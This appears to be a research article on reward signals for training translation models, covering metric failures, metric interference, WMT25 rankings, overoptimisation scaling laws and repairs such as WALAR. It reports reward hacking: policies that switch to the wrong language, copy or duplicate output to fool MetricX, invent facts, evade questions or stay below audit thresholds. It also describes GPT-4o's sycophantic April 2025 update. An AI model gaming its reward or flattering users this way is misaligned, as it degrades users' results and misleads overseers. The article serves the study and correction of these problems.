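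Overlap metrics need no training data, which is an advantage for rare languages. The WMT25 organisers used chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words and word pairs, as their only automatic score for Bhojpuri and Maasai because nobody had established that neural metrics work for those languages. The rank correlation between chrF++ and the human scores, calculated from the published results for the 18 machine systems that people rated in each language, is 0.83 for Bhojpuri but only 0.27 for Maasai. The Maasai figure is hard to interpret because every system scored below 10 out of 100 and the raters barely agreed.

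### What learned scorers get wrong

Learned scorers can recognise a paraphrase, but their accuracy varies widely with the language and the type of text. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter quality estimation metric from 2022, on the hard part of a benchmark designed for reward models. Each item in this part contains two translations of the same sentence with close human ratings, and the scorer has to pick the one that people rated higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

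| Scorer, % correct | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi beat both of the much larger models on translation into Chinese and came within a point of the better one on translation into German. On translation into English, it did only a little better than guessing. A developer who had tested it only on English to Chinese would have missed this weakness.

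In a second test, Gehrmann compared scorers' decisions with human ones on whether a source article supported a summary, using 7,793 examples. A dedicated model trained on ratings from the same collection had a correlation of 0.59 with the human decisions, while no LLM judge exceeded 0.50. The dedicated model may have had an advantage because it learned the quirks of those particular raters, and Gehrmann notes that another study found that LLM judges did better in a similar setting. More worrying for training, the two reasoning models in the test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, although human raters agreed with one another on only 73%. The judges apparently rely on similar features of the text, so a second judge's approval is weak confirmation of the first one's.

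The errors are most serious where a literal translation is fluent but wrong. In *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,444 English translations of Chinese social media posts, which people had scored from 0 to 3. In one post, the writer uses "meter", Chinese internet slang for money, to ask what someone's purchase cost. XCOMET gave 0.880 to the literal translation, a question about how many "meters" the person bought.

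| Scorer | Correlation with human scores | Average score, error-free translations | Average score, severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.212 | 0.532 | 0.569 |
| XCOMET | 0.055 | 0.568 | 0.743 |
| BERTScore | −0.115 | 0.573 | 0.622 |

BERTScore compares texts by the similarity of their word vectors. All three scorers gave higher average scores to translations with severe errors than to translations with none. In 29% of the sample, XCOMET scored a translation above 0.7 although people had given it 0 or 1. Cultural errors affected 47% of the translations in that group, compared with 26% of all the translations.

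Qiu and colleagues blame literal translation, which they say keeps the most tokens in common with the source. That can't be quite right, because a Chinese sentence and its English translation share hardly any tokens. More likely, a multilingual encoder gives a word-for-word translation nearly the same vector as its source. The sample also has unusually heavy slang and equal numbers of good and bad translations, so these correlations don't apply to news or manuals. But training a policy on such posts with XCOMET as the reward would push it toward the literal errors.

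LLM judges did better, though not by as much as their size might suggest. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was at most 0.071 for the three metrics, 0.162 for Qwen3-235B, 0.338 for GPT-5.5 and 0.438 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Giving the small model Qwen3-8B short notes explaining the slang raised its share of exact matches with the human score from 31.6% to 44.4%. This suggests that the judge mainly lacked cultural knowledge. However, the model that wrote the training notes was given the human scores, so the test notes may have revealed part of the answer if they were written the same way.

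Qiu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B as a judge on 13,128 human-scored translations, supplying notes at first and gradually withdrawing them. Without notes, the judge reached a kappa of 0.370, and its scores fell as errors became more severe. In a separate evaluation, 4.9% of translations from a model trained on this judge's scores were low quality, down from 25.6%. The failure therefore came from using learned scorers on a kind of text that their training had not covered, and was not inherent to learned scorers.

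Dialects and rare languages cause similar problems. A quality estimation metric generally has no information about which language the translation should be in, so fluent text in a related language can score well. At WMT25, systems often wrote Swahili when asked for Maasai, and Modern Standard Arabic when asked for the Egyptian dialect. A prompt can give an LLM judge the target language, but the judge may handle that language poorly. Cohere's Command A, which was not built to support Icelandic, scored the human Icelandic translations 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, while human raters placed those translations 10 points above every machine system.

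Kocmi and colleagues also compared the five learned scorers in the WMT25 automatic ranking with one another. For each paragraph, they used each metric's scores to divide the systems into ten equal bands. In 56% of cases, two metrics placed the same translation at least four bands apart, and in 24% at least six. The choice of metric can therefore determine which outputs GRPO reinforces within a group. "Translations" that simply copied the source scored lower on CometKiwi than might be expected, averaging 0.23 compared with 0.55 for human translations.

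Learned scorers also pick up preferences that have little to do with the task. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred their trained policies' summaries partly because they were longer, and a reward model trained on such comparisons can treat length itself as a sign of quality. A familiar style may also raise scores. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic judge ranked the WMT26 systems before the official human results. Human translations written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, while machine drafts corrected by people had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry. The corrected translations may simply be more polished, or the judge may score text higher when it resembles machine output. The paper acknowledges that only human ratings can settle this.

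Social bias can enter in the same way. GAMBIT+ (Filandrianos et al., 2025) is a set of test cases for gender bias in quality estimation metrics. When the source doesn't reveal a doctor's gender but the target language requires one, the masculine and feminine translations are equally faithful and should get equal scores. A small, consistent preference for the masculine form would hardly change a system's average, but GRPO's rescaling of scores within a group would amplify it. In another WMT25 test, which used product reviews written in the first person, most translation systems already favoured masculine forms in Russian and Serbian.

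### Metric interference

So far the texts came first and the scores afterward. Agreement can get worse once a metric has influenced the text. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference. If a metric $M'$ helped to produce translation $h$ of source $x$, the evaluation score with reference $r$ is

$$\hat q = M\big(x,\,h(x;M'),\,r\big)$$

Interference occurs when $M$ and $M'$ are the same metric or share errors. The errors that the evaluation should detect then help shape the translation.

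The clearest experiment used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. A translation model writes a pool of candidates, a metric scores each candidate against the others as if they were references, and the system outputs the one with the highest average score. Pombal and colleagues drew 20 candidates per sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and compared the selected translations with the model's ordinary output. These are the results for English to Chinese (BLEURT is another neural metric that uses a reference).

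| Candidate selected by | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (ordinary output) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

COMET and BLEURT each rose most when used to select the translations. XCOMET rose in both cases, while the two overlap metrics fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. We can't tell from these averages whether the translations improved, because overlap scores are also lower for good paraphrases.

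To separate the two possibilities, Pombal and colleagues examined a gain made without using a metric. They compared ordinary output from the model with ordinary output from its 70-billion-parameter version. In more than 70% of cases, COMET and chrF agreed on whether the translation had got better or worse. When the researchers used COMET to select the output, the two metrics agreed in about 63% of cases, and in about 33% COMET rated the change more favourably than chrF did. Even where chrF had not changed, COMET was almost two points higher on average. Without interference, a COMET gain that large would mean people preferred the new system about 95% of the time. In a comparison on WMT24 data, COMET scores also rose too much relative to human ratings.

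The distortion also affected related metrics. Selecting translations with BLEURT inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than selecting with COMET did. LLM judges had the same problem. When Prometheus 2 selected Chinese-to-English translations, its average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06 out of 5, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Using a metric to choose training data had a milder effect. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by one of three metrics. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. But most metrics also scored models trained on selected data above those trained on random data, and selection by CometKiwi raised BLEU from 21.70 to 26.16. Interference and real improvement can therefore occur together. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning.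 Like data selection, reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, but it applies the metric to every output during training.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MintAdjust, that estimates the score the affected metric would have given without interference. A regression model learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics, using translations that COMET did not influence. Its predictions then replace the affected system's real COMET scores. They tested MintAdjust on a WMT24 system that had used COMET for MBR decoding and had come first in every language pair in the automatic ranking but not in the human one.

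MintAdjust agreed with human rankings only slightly better than unadjusted COMET did, scoring 0.685 versus 0.678 in comparisons with the strongest rival systems. Across all rivals, both scored 0.828. Using only reference-based metrics as inputs raised MintAdjust's score to 0.851. Replacing COMET with another metric did not help. Against the strongest rivals, XCOMET scored 0.648 and chrF 0.456. chrF is less exposed to COMET's errors, but it was much worse at telling good systems apart.

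### The WMT25 rankings

WMT25 provided a test of interference on systems trained for competition. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, combined five learned scores for most language pairs: XCOMET, MetricX, CometKiwi, and the judgements of GPT-4.1 and Command A. They warned before the human evaluation that some entrants had optimised for these metrics and that combining the scores would not fully remove the bias, because learned metrics resemble one another. Professional translators and other bilingual raters then evaluated about 18 systems in each of 16 language pairs.

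Shy-hunyuan-MT, built on a 7-billion-parameter Hunyuan model, came first in the automatic ranking for every pair except English to Bhojpuri. Its developers trained it with GRPO, using rewards from an LLM judge and XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of the XCOMET used in the ranking. In the human ranking, it shared first place in only two pairs, English to Italian and English to Korean, and came joint eighth for Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, reached the top group in 14 pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best of the smaller open systems in ten pairs.

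The largest reversal was for English to Egyptian Arabic.

| System | How it was built | XCOMET | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | GRPO on XCOMET-XXL and an LLM judge | 0.388 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | preference tuning, MBR and quality estimation | 0.337 | 73.3 | 1.4 |
| CommandA-WMT | preference tuning and MBR | 0.311 | 75.4 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general-purpose model | 0.267 | 84.5 | 60.6 |
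| GPT-4.1 | general-purpose model | 0.265 | 84.1 | 77.0 |
| Command A | general-purpose model | 0.238 | 80.0 | 74.0 |

Among these systems, higher XCOMET scores went with lower human scores. Over all 18 machine systems, the rank correlation between the combined automatic ranking and the human scores is −0.27. Interference explains only part of this, since the metrics also failed to penalise standard Arabic. GPT-4.1, which was told the target language, came closer to the human order, although its own translations were among those it scored. It still gave 75 out of 100 to translations that people gave 3.

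English to Czech has no such dialect problem, and the same correlation there is 0.80. Shy-hunyuan-MT dropped only from first to second. Laniqo, a 9-billion-parameter system that used MBR and quality estimation to choose its output, had the second-highest XCOMET score of all the entries, but people placed it 17th of the 19 machine systems they rated. GPT-4.1, a different kind of scorer, gave it the lowest score of those 19.

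Cohere built CommandA-WMT by tuning Command A, and human raters scored both models in eight language pairs. The tuned model had the better automatic ranking in all eight. Raters also scored it higher in six, including English to Czech (82.6 against 76.4), but slightly lower for Czech to German and far lower for Egyptian Arabic. The tuning involved more than learned metrics, and Command A was itself one of the automatic judges, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a metric. It does suggest that a rise in automatic scores often reflects real improvement but can also hide a large drop in quality in one language.

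*North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere's report on a later translation model, says that the older neural metrics XCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge on the WMT26 test set instead. Lavie and colleagues' results support using an LLM judge to rank whole systems, but give less reason to use one as the reward for single translations.

### Checks for a training study

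A study that trains on a metric should report at least one score from a different source. In *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a translation model to look up background information, using a reward that combined COMET and an LLM evaluator. They also report COMET in their test results, but a gain there is hard to interpret, so their BLEU scores are more informative. On English sentences with idioms translated into Chinese, the model that decided when to look something up scored 48.25 BLEU, compared with 44.44 for a version that never did and 44.49 for one that always did. BLEU was not part of the reward, so this gain is less likely to reflect a bias learned from COMET. A fall in BLEU would have been harder to interpret, because it could have meant either worse translations or freer ones.

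Targeted tests can find errors that an average hides, such as wrong names, the wrong dialect or slang translated literally, but they also need a scoring method that is independent of the reward. One WMT25 test used informal Reddit posts with spelling errors and stretched words such as "mooooorreeee", and scored the translations with a version of CometKiwi. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in Icelandic, Russian and Serbian. The test's designers found that the metric sometimes gave higher scores to systems that copied a stretched word instead of translating it. Shy-hunyuan-MT tied for fifth on a different Russian test, which had 465 hand-made items covering specific linguistic problems.

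Human raters are the final check, but a single round of ratings can also mislead. At WMT25, the correlation between raters who scored the same translations ranged from 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, where the failures were obvious, to 0.17 for Maasai, with Chinese at 0.23. Some Serbian raters marked every word of a translation as wrong because it was in Latin script, yet their scores for such texts ranged from 10 to 90. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that different rating methods and metrics ranked the same systems inconsistently. A training study can reduce these problems by having several people rate the outputs from before and after training side by side, without knowing which is which. It can also decide in advance how much a wrong name or a clumsy sentence should count.

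## How does a model exploit a learned scorer?

A policy can exploit a scorer without insight into how the scorer works. A text may score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and any procedure that favours high scores favours both kinds of text.

### What a high score contains

Suppose a policy writes 16 translations of a sentence and a scorer picks the one with the highest score. Each translation has a true quality $Q$, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer gives it a score of $S=Q+E$, where the error $E$ has the same distribution as $Q$ but is independent of it.

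The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of $S$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so the winner's expected score is $1.77\times1.41\approx2.50$. Quality and error have the same spread, so each contributes half of this on average, and the winner's expected quality is only 1.25.

The selected translation is well above average, but its score is twice its actual quality. A perfect scorer would have picked a translation with an expected quality of 1.77. The imperfect scorer would have to choose from about 100 translations to match that.

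| Translations to choose from | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When quality and error both average zero, the expected quality of a text with score $s$ is

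$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

If the error had three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the winning score would be quality.

In this example, quality keeps rising as selection gets stronger. Independent, normally distributed error therefore explains why scores overstate quality, but not why training can make texts worse. That decline requires errors that follow a pattern the policy can learn, such as a bias toward longer sentences.

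### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured how response quality changes as a policy is optimised against a reward model. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the gold model.

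The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score continued to rise. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gold score, one for best-of-$n$ selection and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast the losses build up, but their values differ between the two. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ selection is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 10 for 60,000. The team chose the first formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed its prediction up to $n=60{,}000$.

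Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and at a higher value. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the early gap between the two scores to the kind of error shown in the best-of-16 example. They attribute the later fall mainly to the policy moving away from the reward model's training data and into text where, for example, length may no longer be a sign of quality.

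The gold model is a weakness of this design. It belonged to the same GPT-3 family as the smaller reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors, and the design treats its own errors as real differences in quality. Still, the second formula also fitted results from methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, and found that the formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

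Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a new scaling law derived from information theory. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a gold model of 70 billion. Their law explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. They tested it on best-of-$N$ selection and on policy tilting, which shifts probability toward outputs with high scores, so the evidence is less direct for algorithms such as GRPO. The older formulas are best read as a good early description of the rise and fall, but developers have to measure the constants again for each scorer.

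One possible remedy is to retrain the reward model on fresh outputs during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same distance in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score if the constants stayed the same. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that a reward model trained only on an expert model's numerical scores recovered after each update, but the policy overoptimised it again within 200 steps every time. A version that also learned from the expert's written feedback resisted overoptimisation better.

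### When a KL penalty fails

The usual protection against overoptimisation is the KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail completely if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning huge errors are rare but not extremely rare.

Suppose a scorer's errors average zero, and the starting policy produces a text with an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A new policy can produce such texts with probability $1/t$ and otherwise write as before. About one in $t$ of its texts then has an error above $t$, so its average score rises by about 1 or more, however large $t$ is. The table gives this policy's KL divergence from the starting policy, and the corresponding value for normally distributed errors.

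| Error above | Frequency under the new policy | KL, heavy-tailed errors | KL, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 5,000 |

When the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty shrinks toward zero while the gain in score remains. The policy writes almost everything as it did before, so the quality of its text hardly changes. This works for a gain of any size. When the errors are normally distributed, the penalty soon outweighs the gain.

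Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. Because the result depends on the shape of the error distribution, they tested two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and also searched for sequences with extreme scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. If the chat model had produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time, its average score would have risen by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

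Independent light-tailed errors should not cause the falling curves that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, and give a simple example in which quality has a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exact for texts with quality below −1 or above 1. At each level of quality in between, its errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Texts that score above 1 then have an average quality of about 0.74, while those that score above 3 average only about 0.34. Good texts rarely score as high as the most overrated mediocre ones, so raising the threshold from 1 to 3 selects worse texts on average.

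The measured benefit of a KL penalty varies between experiments. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a penalty greatly improved the final policy with an ordinary reward model, but was unnecessary with one that had learned to give cautious scores to unfamiliar responses. The large improvement is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result, because stopping early helps when training would otherwise continue past the peak gold score.

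*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tested the heavy-tail argument more directly, using attacks in which exploiting the reward model itself produced heavy-tailed scores. An independent gold score rose sharply and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off under a penalty based on Rényi divergence. Rényi divergence gives much more weight than KL divergence does to texts whose probability has increased enormously. In the table's heavy-tailed example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 2.4 to 9.2 as the KL divergence falls from 0.37 to 0.002.

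Another approach steers training toward regions where the reward is more accurate, rather than limiting how far the policy moves. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does this by favouring policies for which the training gradient is small. This method did better than a KL penalty in a range of experiments, including one in which the policy could otherwise exploit an LLM judge of maths answers.

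Scorers with a fixed range, such as MetricX or a judge that marks out of 10, can't make arbitrarily large errors, so the heavy-tail argument doesn't apply to them. Policies still exploit them, so systematic errors are a more important problem than heavy-tailed ones for most translation rewards.

### The exploit depends on the scorer

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models that were equally accurate but had different faults. After training, 41% to 66% of the gain in score did not show up under gold reward models. The share in the best-of-16 example, one half, falls within that range, but in this study the gold score levelled off instead of continuing to rise.

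Neither reward model checked facts. One scored confident, specific statements higher, and policies trained on it invented details about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of tests. The other scored answers that looked diligent higher, and policies trained on it evaded 67% to 98% of factual questions. Accuracy on a shared test set is therefore a poor predictor of which fault a policy will exploit. Wang and colleagues found that frequent audits reduced the unsupported gain, but they also saw early signs that policies learned to stay just below an audit's threshold.

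Mathematics offers a clearer test because a program can check the answers. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition problems. The only reward came from process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The scores rose to nearly perfect levels, above 0.9, while accuracy stayed below 4%, and stylistic shortcuts accounted for about 43% of the gain in reward. One reward model led to elaborate but flawed reasoning, and the other to short solutions that avoided errors by containing very little. The problems were probably too hard for such a small policy, so the experiment doesn't show that the policy gave up correct answers for style.

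A reward model that is highly accurate before RL training begins can still be exploited. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for video subtitles to prefer GPT-4o's translations to those of Qwen2.5-7B, the model they planned to improve. It chose correctly 99.5% of the time, but the task was easy because each model's translations were very uniform. During GRPO training, the reward kept rising while GPT-4o's rating of the translations improved and then got worse. Some high-scoring outputs included translations of lines that were not in the source. GPT-4o was not a neutral judge, since it had also written the preferred translations, but the invented lines are errors whoever judges them. To address the problem, the team kept retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs.

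### What MetricX failed to notice

*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of this problem in translation. The paper aims to improve translation into languages with few human translations. Because it has no reference translations to compare against, it uses MetricX-24 for quality estimation, with the sign reversed so that scores run from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

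MetricX gave good scores to outputs with obvious faults. The table shows its scores for a model's outputs when the model was supposed to translate two English sentences into Chinese. In the first sentence, two sports bodies share the goal of making gymnastics safe. In the second, the founder of the doorbell company Ring says he started the company because he could not hear his doorbell from his garage.

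| Output | Gymnastics sentence | Doorbell sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into the wrong language (Korean, Japanese) | −2.36 | −3.59 |
| English paraphrase, not a translation | −3.08 | −0.66 |
| Chinese with added content | −2.05 | −3.70 |

The translation in the gymnastics example adds a clause about athletes concentrating on training without worrying about safety. The Chinese version of the doorbell sentence is worse because it says the company's main business was attracting customers with doorbells. Yet all six outputs score within four points of perfect. XCOMET has similar gaps and gave the Korean translation 97.90 out of 100.

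The wrong-language scores arise because MetricX, like most quality estimation metrics, doesn't take the target language as input. An exact copy of the source preserves the meaning best, and Liu and colleagues report that MetricX gives it a perfect score.

They then trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual language model, with GRPO and MetricX as the only reward. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%, and the model learned to repeat the source sentence. BLEU fell from 17.3 to 2.4. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse.

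A smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, found a different exploit in preliminary tests. In every case, it wrote its translation, added a label meaning "Chinese translation", and repeated the translation. MetricX can also work with a reference appended to the input, so Liu and colleagues think it treated the second copy as a reference that matched the translation perfectly. The larger models they tested did not do this.

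### Repairing the reward

Their solution, called WALAR, adds a language check and a word-alignment score to MetricX. The aligner looks for pairs of source and output words with similar meanings. If it finds $k$ pairs between a source of $m$ tokens and an output of $n$ tokens, precision is $k/n$, recall is $k/m$, and the alignment score is their harmonic mean, F1. Added content lowers precision and omissions lower recall. The full reward is

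$$r=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if the output is in the wrong language}\\ \text{MetricX}+20\cdot F_1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For a ten-token source, a ten-token translation with eight aligned pairs has an F1 of 0.80, which adds 16 points. If the model pads the translation to 20 tokens without adding any aligned pairs, F1 falls to 0.53 and the bonus to 10.7. That loss of 5.3 points is larger than any difference between the MetricX scores in the table above.

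The alignment score alone would reward copying even more, because every word of a copied sentence aligns with itself. The language check prevents this by giving the copy −25. A model could still leave some source words untranslated in an otherwise correct sentence, and the ordinary language detector often missed these mixtures. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second tool that finds and masks the foreign words before the other checks.

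The large penalty also changes what GRPO learns. If seven outputs in a group of eight earn 13 points and one earns −25, their advantages are about +0.38 and −2.65. A one-point difference between two good translations then changes the advantage by only about 0.08. While wrong-language outputs are common, training mostly teaches the model to use the right language. Once those outputs disappear, small differences in MetricX and alignment regain their full effect.

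### Did the repair work?

Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX with each version of the reward. The table shows results averaged over 1,414 translation directions into and out of seven languages, including English, Arabic and Swahili. The evaluation used reference translations and gave wrong-language outputs the lowest possible XCOMET score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average tokens | BLEU | XCOMET |
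|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 7.67% | 83.0 | 17.3 | 65.0 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.44% | 65.2 | 19.5 | 71.3 |

The language check solved the largest problem, but BLEU was still lower than before training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to added content, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the outputs after this training were slightly shorter on average than the original model's. Adding word alignment brought the average length close to the references' 62.0 tokens and raised BLEU above its starting level.

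The paper says the full reward scored best on both BLEU and XCOMET, but XCOMET was slightly higher without word alignment. BLEU is more informative here because XCOMET resembles the metric used in training and tends to overlook added content. However, BLEU is also biased, since rewarding word-by-word correspondence may favour literal translations that share more words with the reference.

The weight of 20 was a compromise. Without word alignment, BLEU on the validation set was 12.9. A weight of 5 raised it to 18.3 and gave the highest XCOMET score. BLEU peaked at 19.7 with a weight of 20, but both neural metrics declined slightly. At 25, BLEU dropped to 16.7 and the neural metrics declined again, possibly because the policy had begun to exploit the aligner.

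WALAR produced smaller gains in two other models, raising BLEU from 13.8 to 14.3 for Qwen3-8B and from 16.0 to 17.0 for TranslateGemma-4B. LLaMAX's average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, an LLM judge that saw the references, rose from 57.3 to 67.0 out of 100. NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model with only 1.3 billion parameters, still had a much higher average BLEU of 24.3.

Another comparison shows how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations per sentence, selected the one with the highest WALAR reward, and trained LLaMAX to imitate the selected translations. This gave about 70% of the full method's BLEU gain but only about 36% of its XCOMET gain. Reinforcement learning added most on XCOMET, the measure closest to its reward, which suggests that some of the additional XCOMET gain was metric interference.

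Native speakers compared the original LLaMAX with the WALAR version in two directions, without knowing which was which. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred WALAR's translation in 42% of cases, rated the two as equal in 34%, and preferred the original in 24%. From English to Kannada, the shares were 51%, 39% and 10%. This is good evidence of real improvement in those directions. It doesn't show that people would prefer the full reward to the version without word alignment, because the speakers didn't compare those two.

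Most of the inputs to WALAR's formula come from trained models. The language detector, GlotLID, is a trained classifier, and the aligner uses vectors from BGE-M3, a trained multilingual network. Only the thresholds, the weights and the way of combining the parts are deterministic. The policy can therefore exploit errors in the detector or aligner, just as it exploited MetricX. The evaluation also used GlotLID to measure the share of wrong-language outputs after training, so that figure would miss any GlotLID errors the policy had learned to exploit. A second detector, or a speaker of the language, would be a better check.

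### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Similar problems have reached users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it aimed to please people instead of helping them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

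OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often identifies a real mistake, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the episode, says more simply that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

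OpenAI doesn't describe how it turned ratings into rewards. Users had not rated the new responses generated in training, so a model probably predicted their ratings, which would make this a learned reward. The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI published no comparison of training with and without this signal. It calls its explanation an early assessment and names other possible causes, including changes to the model's memory of past conversations.

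The tests before release failed partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence as the reward. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of users and examined measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results were good, as expected from a model trained to earn such ratings. Its other automatic tests also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later added tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over behaviour problems, even when user ratings were positive.

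## How does a model exploit a deterministic rule?

Unlike WALAR's language detector and word aligner, a word count is not trained, so it is as accurate on text from the thousandth training step as on text from the first. But a policy can still exploit the difference between what the rule checks and what people want.

Suppose a developer trains a model to write letters asking a shop for a refund, and the only rule is that the letter must contain the word "refund". A letter that says "I do not want a refund" passes, which is a false positive. A letter that says "Please return my money" makes the request but fails, which is a false negative. "Give me a refund, you crooks" passes and does ask for a refund, but the rule doesn't include a check for politeness, which is an omission. Rewriting the rule can reduce false positives or false negatives, but reducing one often increases the other. Fixing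 an omission requires an additional check.

Maths problems have known answers, so all three can be measured on them. In a small 2026 experiment, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters attempted school word problems from the GSM8K collection and had to put its final answer inside a pair of tags. An LLM judge read 500 outputs and found the right final answer in 140. Three simple rules produced very different errors on the same outputs.

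| An output passes if the right number is | Wrong answers passed (of 360) | Right answers failed (of 140) |
|---|---|---|
| anywhere in the output | 57 | 5 |
| the last number in the output | 5 | 12 |
| inside the tags | 2 | 96 |

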